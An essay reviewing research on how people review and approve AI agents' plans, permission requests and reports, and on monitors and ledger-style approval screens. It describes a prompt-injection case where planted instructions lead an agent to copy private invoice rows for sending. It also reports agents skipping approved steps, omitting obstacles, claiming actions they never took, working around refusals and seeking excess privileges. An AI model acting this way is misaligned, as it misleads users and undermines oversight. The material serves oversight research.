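In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people an assistant that wrote numbered plans for everyday tasks and then carried them out in a simulation. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is much weaker than current models. Three of its six plans were flawed. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent as it worked, some could do both, and 63 could do neither. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce the right outcome.

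The table covers the 63 people who could not intervene.

| Task | Plan | People who trusted the plan | Runs with a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Change some alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

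People trusted almost everything. Their answers barely distinguished the plans that worked from the plan that never did.

In the currency task, the user wanted two exchanges, and the plan put both in a single step. Because the agent could perform only one action per step, the agent left one exchange out. Someone who read the plan for its gist would have seen both exchanges and approved it, which counts against the gist standard. But a verbatim standard that tested only recall would have been no better, because a participant could have memorized every line and still missed the problem unless they also remembered from the tutorial why the division into steps mattered.

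The trip to Japan went wrong in a different way. The plan was fine, but the agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request when carrying it out. Even a careful reading of the plan would not have revealed this. The success rate rose to 23% among people who could not edit the plan but could correct the agent as it worked.

He et al. counted trust in any flawed plan as a mistake, which seems harsh for the credit card task, where the flawed plan usually worked. The results from the currency plan are much better evidence of misplaced trust.

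Letting people edit the plans did not make their trust more accurate. Their edits fixed the currency task only 10–13% of the time and made some sound plans worse. In the alarm task, correct results fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan but not the actions that followed.

He and colleagues found that people trusted plausible plans that were wrong, and suggest that the plans misled people by looking plausible. The plans had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the user had asked for, and one participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement". This explanation is a reasonable guess, but the researchers did not compare neat plans with untidy ones, so they did not show that plausibility caused the trust.

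### A permitted step that completes a forbidden job

Many agents ask for approval of one action at a time, so the reviewer may never see the whole plan. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this hides the problem. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent reads a document containing planted instructions and follows them, copying the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name looks ordinary. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's restriction.

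The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave 20 of them each of four approval screens:

- **Short prompt:** a brief description of the action
- **Exact arguments:** the description plus the precise details of the action, such as the file and the recipient
- **Full log:** all of this plus the user's original instructions and everything the agent had done, in time order
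- **Cumulative Consent Ledger:** the same facts as the full log, organized around the consequence of the action

For the invoices, the ledger shows the user's restriction word for word at the top and the file's history beside the exact transfer. Just above the approve and deny buttons, the reviewer can read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor, and can open the events behind that statement. The ledger does not label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the consequence with the restriction.

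Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six about harmless requests and six about requests that broke the user's restrictions, for 960 decisions in total. The main measure was the *unsafe approval rate*, the share of restriction-breaking requests that volunteers approved.

| | Short prompt | Exact arguments | Full log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
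| Harmless requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension score | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The unsafe approval rate fell by 22.5 percentage points between the short prompt and the full log, and by another 8.3 points between the log and the ledger. But the short prompt was not a fair test of gist, because a faithful summary of the invoice request would have mentioned the raw rows, which were the decisive detail. The comparison shows that people approve harmful actions when they aren't told what makes those actions harmful.

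The log and the ledger are the more useful comparison for gist and detail, because both contained the same facts but only the ledger put them together. If people could easily work out the gist from the details, the ledger should not have helped.

The ledger may not have reduced unsafe approvals. After adjusting for the type of task, the length of the workflow and the order of the decisions, Hossain and colleagues estimated that it reduced them by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. People made 29 unsafe approvals in 120 decisions with the ledger, and 39 in 120 with the other screen. Even if a different person had made each decision, a gap of ten could easily be luck. Only 20 people used each screen, and someone who is careless once is likely to be careless again, which makes a chance gap of that size more likely. The researchers did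 not register their analysis in advance, and they don't say whether they assigned people to the screens at random.

The adjusted 5.1-point gain in comprehension was uncertain for the same reasons. But reviewers decided about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log, perhaps because they didn't have to reconstruct as much of what had happened.

Hossain and colleagues had no group that saw the consequence statement without the evidence. Their test of the ledger therefore compared gist and detail together with detail alone, and it can't show whether a reviewer who read only the statement would have done just as well. They also didn't score gist and verbatim understanding separately, although some of the medical trials did.

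The ledger had no advantage when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the ledger. Both groups rejected most of these requests, but the consequence statement apparently did not help them do so.

Hossain and colleagues think one statement may be too compressed to explain a long chain. The way the system traces files might also contribute, because it treats a new file as descended from everything the agent read to make it, even if the agent copied none of the content. Suppose the agent puts raw rows into a spreadsheet, calculates totals from it and exports the totals as a PDF. The PDF descends from the raw rows, but it may contain nothing the user wanted to keep private. After several steps like this, a reviewer who is told only that the file came from raw rows has to look at the details to tell whether sending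 it would do any harm.

### The cost of more careful reviewers

Reviewers who had more information also turned down more harmless requests. The group with the short prompt approved 110 of 120, compared with 103 for the group with the ledger. In the study, this was a good trade-off because the ledger group approved 37 fewer unsafe requests.

But half of the requests in the study were unsafe. If only 1 in 100 were unsafe and reviewers behaved the same way, replacing the short prompt with the ledger would stop about 31 more unsafe actions and block about 580 more harmless ones over 10,000 requests. That is well worth it if an unsafe action costs $500,000 and a wrongly blocked one delays work by a few minutes, but it might not be if the firm can restore everything from a backup. Reviewers would probably also become less careful if they rarely saw a violation, and Hossain and colleagues expect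 habit to be the main danger in that case.

The researchers also built a monitor to do some of this work automatically. It traces the files and compares each action with the user's restrictions. It flagged 107 of 120 violations and raised 5 false alarms on 120 harmless cases. When they let it block whatever it flagged or could not judge, one agent's unsafe actions in 120 attacks fell from 52 to 6, a drop of about 88%. The number of harmless jobs the agent finished fell from 104 to 100. Reviewers with the ledger rejected 76% of unsafe requests, but on different cases.

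When some of the agent's activity went unrecorded, the share of multi-step violations the monitor caught fell from 86% to 64%. A ledger that relied on the monitor would then sometimes leave out the most important consequence. The volunteers saw only correct statements, so the study doesn't show how many would have noticed a wrong one.

### More confidence without more errors found

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The researchers used summaries that could repeat the agent's mistakes.

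In the first study, people used the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three of those six users noticed.

In the second study, people looked at finished work and judged whether the answer was correct. They saw one of three kinds of summary, along with the full record of what the agent had done:

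- A flowchart of the agent's steps, with which they recognized 39% of the wrong answers
- A short text with links to the evidence, with which they recognized 52%
- A list of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed, with which they recognized 65%

The researchers used different tasks for each kind of summary, so some of the gap may reflect how hard the tasks were. Several people said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One who wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" may well have had the right gist of the process, but the error was inside one of the steps. A summary of how the agent worked and a summary of whether the result meets the user's needs both convey a gist, but the second seems more useful to someone deciding whether to accept the result.

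In the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into the agent's normal screen and linked each item to the evidence. Twelve new people judged four answers with this design and four with the normal screen. Half of the answers were wrong.

Overall accuracy was 77% with the new design and 73% with the old one. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that people recognized 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each design, so the small gain came only from rejecting two fewer correct answers with the new one.

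The new design raised people's confidence when they missed an error, from an average of 3.6 out of 7 with the old design to 4.8. With the new design, people who missed an error were more confident than people who found one, who averaged 4.2. People who recognized an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new design and 271 with the old one, although with so few people that difference could be chance.

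One design helped people find errors faster but also made them overconfident. The results don't show that the first effect caused the second. The researchers suspect the design's green check marks, which they had prepared by hand from the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the screen showed a check mark beside that requirement. A row of check marks gave reviewers a clear gist, but it could wrongly suggest that they didn't need to look at the details, even though these were easy to reach. The ledger was safer in this respect because it drew on a separate record of the agent's actions.

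People may look at the evidence and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment with 36 people overseeing agents, participants tested the agents' work and looked over the results, but often didn't get the evidence they needed to spot a hidden defect. How often they detected defects varied a lot between tasks, but their confidence stayed about the same. A company therefore can't use reviewers' confidence, or how often they open the details, to judge whether they are catching errors.

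### Developers and their agents' plans

Programmers have more experience than most people in approving agents' plans. Many coding agents have a plan mode, in which the agent studies the code and proposes changes before making any. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten people who build software about how they use these plans. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or simply approving them. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand.

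They often did so because they could undo the changes or expected to check the result, and both can be good reasons. One interviewee spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line. Another barely looked at the code because they had already seen the plan. Either approach can work, but if one person on a team skims the plan and another skims the code, the team may end up with nobody checking either.

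Some problems were not in the plan itself. One interviewee described a plan that required a connection the company's network did not allow. The restriction appeared only deep in another team's documentation, which the agent had overlooked. A reviewer who had memorized every step of the plan could still have approved it. They also needed to know what the agent had assumed and where it had looked.

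The researchers designed Waypoint to provide this. It shows the plan's scope, assumptions, main decisions and tests, and puts the agent's detailed instructions in collapsed sections that the reviewer can open. Like the ledger, it combines the main points with access to the details.

Sixteen developers then planned two new features for a bookmark manager they had never worked on. One feature let users restore deleted bookmarks, and the other let them arrange lists by hand. Each developer used Waypoint for one feature and the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex for the other.

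Participants spent an average of 18.0 minutes reviewing and revising with Waypoint, compared with 8.2 minutes with the ordinary mode. They also raised more points with Waypoint, and more of them were about substance. They made 20 requests for tests or evidence with Waypoint and 6 with the ordinary mode, and they corrected or added required behavior 15 times instead of 7. With the ordinary mode, they more often asked the agent to present the plan differently.

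Developers were more willing to let the agent carry out the Waypoint plan without further changes (3.9 out of 5, against 3.4), and 15 of the 16 said Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do. But their scores on a short quiz were not significantly different with Waypoint.

This looks like another case of confidence rising without understanding, but the quiz was a poor test of gist. The developers answered three questions from memory, two about how the existing code worked and one about how the plan handled a particular requirement. A developer could get all three wrong and still know that users would be able to restore their deleted bookmarks. With three questions and 16 people, the quiz could also have missed a real improvement.

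### What happened to the 32 approved plans

Felder and colleagues then had the agents carry out all 32 plans without human help. Every result passed every test of the required features, as did the results of 16 further attempts in which the agents had no plan. Reviewing the plans therefore made no measurable difference on these tests, because there were no failures to prevent.

But the tests did not cover everything. One agent working from an ordinary plan passed them all despite stopping after the server code, without making the planned changes to the website and mobile app. Anyone who approved that plan received only part of the feature they had agreed to.

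The researchers checked whether the agents had done what the developers asked for during review. Of the requests that made it into the approved plans, they could check 51 against the finished work. The agents followed 31 of 33 in the Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 in the ordinary plans. The two sets contained different kinds of request, so the gap does not prove that Waypoint makes agents more likely to follow requests. Waypoint also kept guiding the agent while it wrote the code, and required evidence for each test the agent marked as passed. This took longer and cost more, an average of $4.15 per feature instead of $3.29.

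Six of the seven requests that agents ignored in the ordinary plans concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in small stages. A user could easily overlook these omissions because the finished feature might look the same either way. One developer had asked the agent to compare its finished work with every requirement in the original request. The agent added this step to the plan and the developer approved it, but the agent finished without making the comparison.

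## Plan approval and reporting in deployed AI agents

People in experiments review plans for work that isn't theirs, and they know they are being studied. Companies and researchers have also collected evidence from people who use agents in their own jobs. This evidence is harder to interpret because nobody knows how many of the plans were faulty, but it bears on whether people engage with the gist of what an agent proposes and whether the gist they receive is true.

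### Rejected plans and approved commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask users to approve a whole plan or a single action, such as running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans and 3% of the individual permission requests.

One would expect this gap if people judge proposals by their gist. A developer can see what will change from a plan to "move all the login checks into one file", but has to decipher a command full of abbreviations and file paths first. If plans are easier to judge, people will find more to object to in them.

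Other explanations fit the figures equally well. Some rejections are probably matters of taste, since a developer who prefers a different software library has to reject the plan to get it. Most commands are also harmless, as Anthropic accepts. If only one command in a hundred were objectionable, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. And people often choose when to ask for a plan. Some developers whom Felder and colleagues interviewed for Waypoint used planning only for large or unfamiliar work, where they would expect to find more problems.

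A plan also combines many decisions. Suppose a user objects to 3% of individual steps and rejects any plan that contains a step they object to. If the objections are independent, the user will reject 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%, of 16-step plans. The same scrutiny of each step could therefore produce both of Anthropic's figures.

Anthropic thinks the 3% figure suggests that many users click through prompts by reflex. It published the figures to explain why an automated check, auto mode, would replace most permission prompts by default, so it had a reason to emphasize the weaknesses of manual review. Its reading still has some support, because 62% of users had at some point switched the prompts off or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands (instructions to the operating system). These users have presumably removed many of the most routine requests, so the ones they still see should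 be riskier than average.

Anthropic also planted one dangerous command in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions. The testers caught only 13.6% of the commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, but the result is still much better evidence of inattention than a low rejection rate.

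Engineers using HULA, a coding agent built into an industrial issue tracker, rejected a smaller share of plans than Claude Code users did. HULA requires engineers to approve a plan of changes to particular files before it writes any code. Felder and colleagues report that engineers approved 82% of the plans that HULA successfully generated. The equivalent figure for Claude Code is 61%, if every plan that users didn't reject counts as approved.

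HULA's plans may have been better, or its engineers may have looked at them less closely. An engineer who studies a good plan and one who doesn't read it both click "approve". Most people in He and colleagues' experiment trusted even a plan that never worked, so a high approval rate can occur even when the plans are bad. To learn anything about users' understanding from these rates, a company would also have to record what users thought they were approving and how the work turned out.

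### How practitioners decide

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Forty-eight percent said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. Some looked only at part of the request, such as the file name.

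Most respondents sorted requests into broad kinds. Ninety-eight percent were more willing to grant read-only access, and 77% checked more carefully when a request would let the agent write, delete or gain extra privileges. Two-thirds were less likely to approve a request that did not fit the task. Interviewees also considered whether they could undo the action.

According to fuzzy-trace theory, people try categorical gists like these first. A developer who asks "will this change anything?" and "did I ask for this?" can deal with many requests without deciphering the commands. However, the study did not test the theory, and the respondents were describing their own habits. A third of them admitted becoming less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher.

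Sorting requests this way can let harmful actions through. One interviewee gave an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent changed other projects too. The interviewee knew where the agent could work but was wrong about what it would do there. "Read-only" can mislead similarly, because an agent that has only read a customer list can later put the names in an email.

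Refusals also have a gist. Another interviewee turned down several requests from Codex while fixing a bug. The agent stopped asking but continued the task another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting those refusals. Salerno and colleagues note that a user who refuses to let an agent open a password file may be ruling out only that file, or anything that requires the password. Software that applies the refusal only to the exact request follows it verbatim but may miss what the user meant.

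Of the 115 respondents, 73% believed that they fully understood what their agents did, but 63% also had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed. These answers can be compatible, since a person can understand a report without believing it.

### From plan to action

If an agent doesn't follow its plan, a user who understands the plan will still be wrong about what happens. Felder and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which some developers treated the plan as a stand-in for the agent's work. These developers assumed the agent would follow the plan, so they could spend less time reviewing the code.

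Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, tested that assumption on 21,120 attempts by a coding agent to resolve reported software issues. The agent ran on four different models. The standard plan told it to:

1. Find the relevant code.
2. Write a test that reproduces the bug.
3. Change the code.
4. Test the change.

The researchers also tried leaving out the plan, removing or adding phases, changing the order and repeating the plan as the agent worked.

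Each attempt received three scores, each with a maximum of 1. The first was the share of planned phases that the agent carried out, and the second was the share that it carried out in the right order. The third fell below 1 if the agent added phases that were not in the plan. The overall score is the cube root of their product. For example, an agent that finds the code, changes it and stops has completed two of the four planned phases in the right order and added none, so it scores (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63. The agent never tested anything, though its score may sound like reasonable compliance.

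The models departed from the plan in different ways. Devstral-small consistently completed the four phases in order but added others. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the test that reproduces the bug, especially on easier problems. DeepSeek-V3 rarely added anything but often omitted phases or did them in the wrong order. On a harder set of problems, compliance was 13% lower on average.

All four models are much weaker than the best current ones. The plan was also a standing instruction written by the agent's designers, and no user had reviewed or approved it. The Waypoint study is closer to what a real approver faces, and its agents also ignored some requests in plans that developers had approved.

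Many departures from a plan don't matter to the person who approved it. When Liu and colleagues told the agents to change the code before writing the test that reproduces the bug, Devstral-small wrote the test first. A developer who had approved the plan, understanding it as "fix the bug and check that the fix works", would still have been right about what the agent would do. The developer would have been wrong if the agent had skipped the final test, even though skipping a step may seem no bigger a departure than swapping two.

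*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) found what it calls behavioral drift in 86% of ordinary attempts on one set of programming problems and 78% on another. But drift included going back and forth between actions as well as violating the plan, and some of the unplanned behavior in successful attempts seemed productive. These percentages therefore probably overstate how often an approver would have been misled about something important.

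Users complain about agents that abandon approved plans. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 descriptions of agents mishandling work users had given them. In 11.5% of these, the agent departed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had accepted. One user complained, in the researchers' paraphrase, "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else."

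These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents abandon plans. A broader category that also includes ignored instructions fell from 31% of complaints in January 2025 to 21% in June 2026. Agents may have followed instructions more reliably, or users may have complained more about other problems. Complaints about agents wasting time or money rose over the same period.

### From events to report

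After an agent acts, the user often learns what happened from the agent itself. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced two models that performed about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most of the company's tests of whether models behave as intended. In two tests, however, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

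Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the safety report that accompanied the release, calls the problems the models left out of their reports "known obstacles". The models had run into these problems, which makes the omissions worse than if they had never noticed the missing file and so could not have reported it.

An agent's report can give the wrong gist even when every sentence in it is true. Suppose an agent reports that it "updated the sales forecast from the regional figures", but it could not open one region's file and used last year's numbers for that region instead. The sentence is accurate as far as it goes, but it leads the reader to think the whole forecast is up to date.

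A report can also mislead by overgeneralizing, or stating something more broadly than the facts support. One of the Reddit users discovered that an agent had reported updating all 15 files when it had updated only 14. Any summary has to leave out exceptions, and this omission might have been harmless if the remaining file contained only notes, but if that file contained the code that checks passwords, it would matter more than the other 14 together.

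Of the complaints Mittal and colleagues found, 10.3% were about agents reporting actions they never took. The researchers also asked 73 experienced users to rate short descriptions of different failures. The failures users rated most serious tended to be the ones they thought hardest to notice. Only 14 to 17 users rated each failure, and they judged how noticeable it would be without trying to detect it themselves. But if serious failures really are harder to notice, complaints will underrepresent them.

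Some practitioners already treat a report without evidence as a warning sign. One of Salerno's interviewees steps in when an agent "claims to have done something but doesn't show me the changes". In the survey, 74% said they reviewed an agent's changes themselves. Reviewing the changes works better for a programmer, who can read the changed code, than for someone who asked an agent to research a purchase or reorganize a calendar.

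### Understanding a false report

Suppose the agent tidying the shared drive asks for approval again after copying the old files to the archive. It tried to copy 3,400 files, but 288 failed because they were too large. The agent writes, "Old files archived. Delete the originals?" The manager approves, believing that anyone who needs a file can retrieve it for the next 90 days.

The manager fully understood the message but did not meet the gist standard, which requires a correct grasp of the decision, in this case to destroy 288 files that had no copy. The manager is like a patient whose surgeon said that the neck operation could not cause a stroke. Memorizing the agent's exact words would not have helped. Whether the approval is valid may depend on what the agent knew and withheld, but the manager was not adequately informed in either case.

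The manager would get full marks on a comprehension test that used the agent's message as the answer key. A test of whether people understand an agent's report therefore has to compare their answers with what the agent actually did.

A faithful message would have been only slightly longer: "3,112 old files archived. 288 were too large to copy. Delete the originals?"

### Keeping the gist true

Developers can try to make agents more faithful. When Liu and colleagues repeated the plan to the agent every five steps, DeepSeek-V3 followed it more closely, and all four models resolved more of the software issues. OpenAI says that instructions it added to Codex substantially reduced the omissions by its new models. But making misleading reports less common doesn't help a user tell which reports are misleading.

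**Recorded events.** Software can build the summary from a record of what happened, as Hossain and colleagues' ledger did, instead of relying on the agent's own account. On the shared drive, an ordinary program could count the 3,112 completed copies and 288 errors and put both numbers in the request. *Loop Engineering* (2026) describes a similar design for coding agents. The design saves machine-readable receipts as work moves between stages and reserves human effort for the most consequential points.

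In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 58% asked for persistent information or audit logs, but 42% said they sometimes skipped or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. A long log could therefore easily go unread. A log also doesn't show which events matter. It can show that the agent deleted a folder called "Signed contracts", but not that the firm has to keep those contracts for seven years.

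A second AI system, acting as an independent summarizer, might identify the contracts as important. In the survey, 39% of respondents already used another tool or agent to check an agent's work. The second system needs to see the record and the user's original request. If it reads only the first agent's report, it will probably repeat the omission.

Anthropic's auto mode is an independent check of this kind, although it reviews actions and doesn't write reports. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode caught the mismatch. It also blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the test with paid testers.

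The evidence from real use is consistent with this but weaker. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found that 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode was opt-in at the time, and people may have used it for different work.

None of this shows that a second system would notice an incomplete report. A reviewer can recognize a dangerous command by reading it, but will notice a missing fact only if they know to look for it. Two models with similar training may also miss the same things.

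The manager could spot-check the archived files by opening some of them before approving the deletion. How well this works depends on how common the problem is. The table assumes that the manager picks files at random from the original 3,400 and can always tell whether a copy exists.

| Files that failed to copy | Chance of finding at least one in 20 checks | Chance of finding at least one in 100 checks |
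|---|---|---|
| 288 | 83% | Over 99.9% |
| 34 | 18% | 64% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 3% |

Twenty checks would probably have exposed the agent's false report and would take the manager only a few minutes, but they would be very unlikely to reveal that a single valuable contract was missing. The manager should therefore also check the most important files, which requires some idea of which ones those are. The sample has to come from the original list, because checking files already in the archive can't reveal which ones are missing.

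An agent could also be required to ask for approval again whenever its plan changes. The manager approved a plan to copy files and then delete them, so when 288 files failed to copy, the agent should have told the manager and asked again before deleting them.

Agents depart from plans so often that asking again about every departure would be a mistake. The paid testers became less careful as the prompts accumulated. People new to agents may also struggle with constant messages. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 such people use two commercial agents for tasks like planning a holiday, and found that the agents produced an overwhelming amount of communication.

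The agent should instead ask again when the change could alter the user's answer. Deleting files without an archive copy would do so, while writing a test earlier than planned rarely would. Someone has to define such changes in advance, however, and users may not be good at it. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The participants' own rules blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the review to a model. Most of these rules required the agent to ask the participant at the time, and participants then explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

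When the agent asks again, it also has to explain what has changed, since "Continue with the cleanup?" would probably get another automatic yes. It can leave the 288 files in place until it gets an answer.
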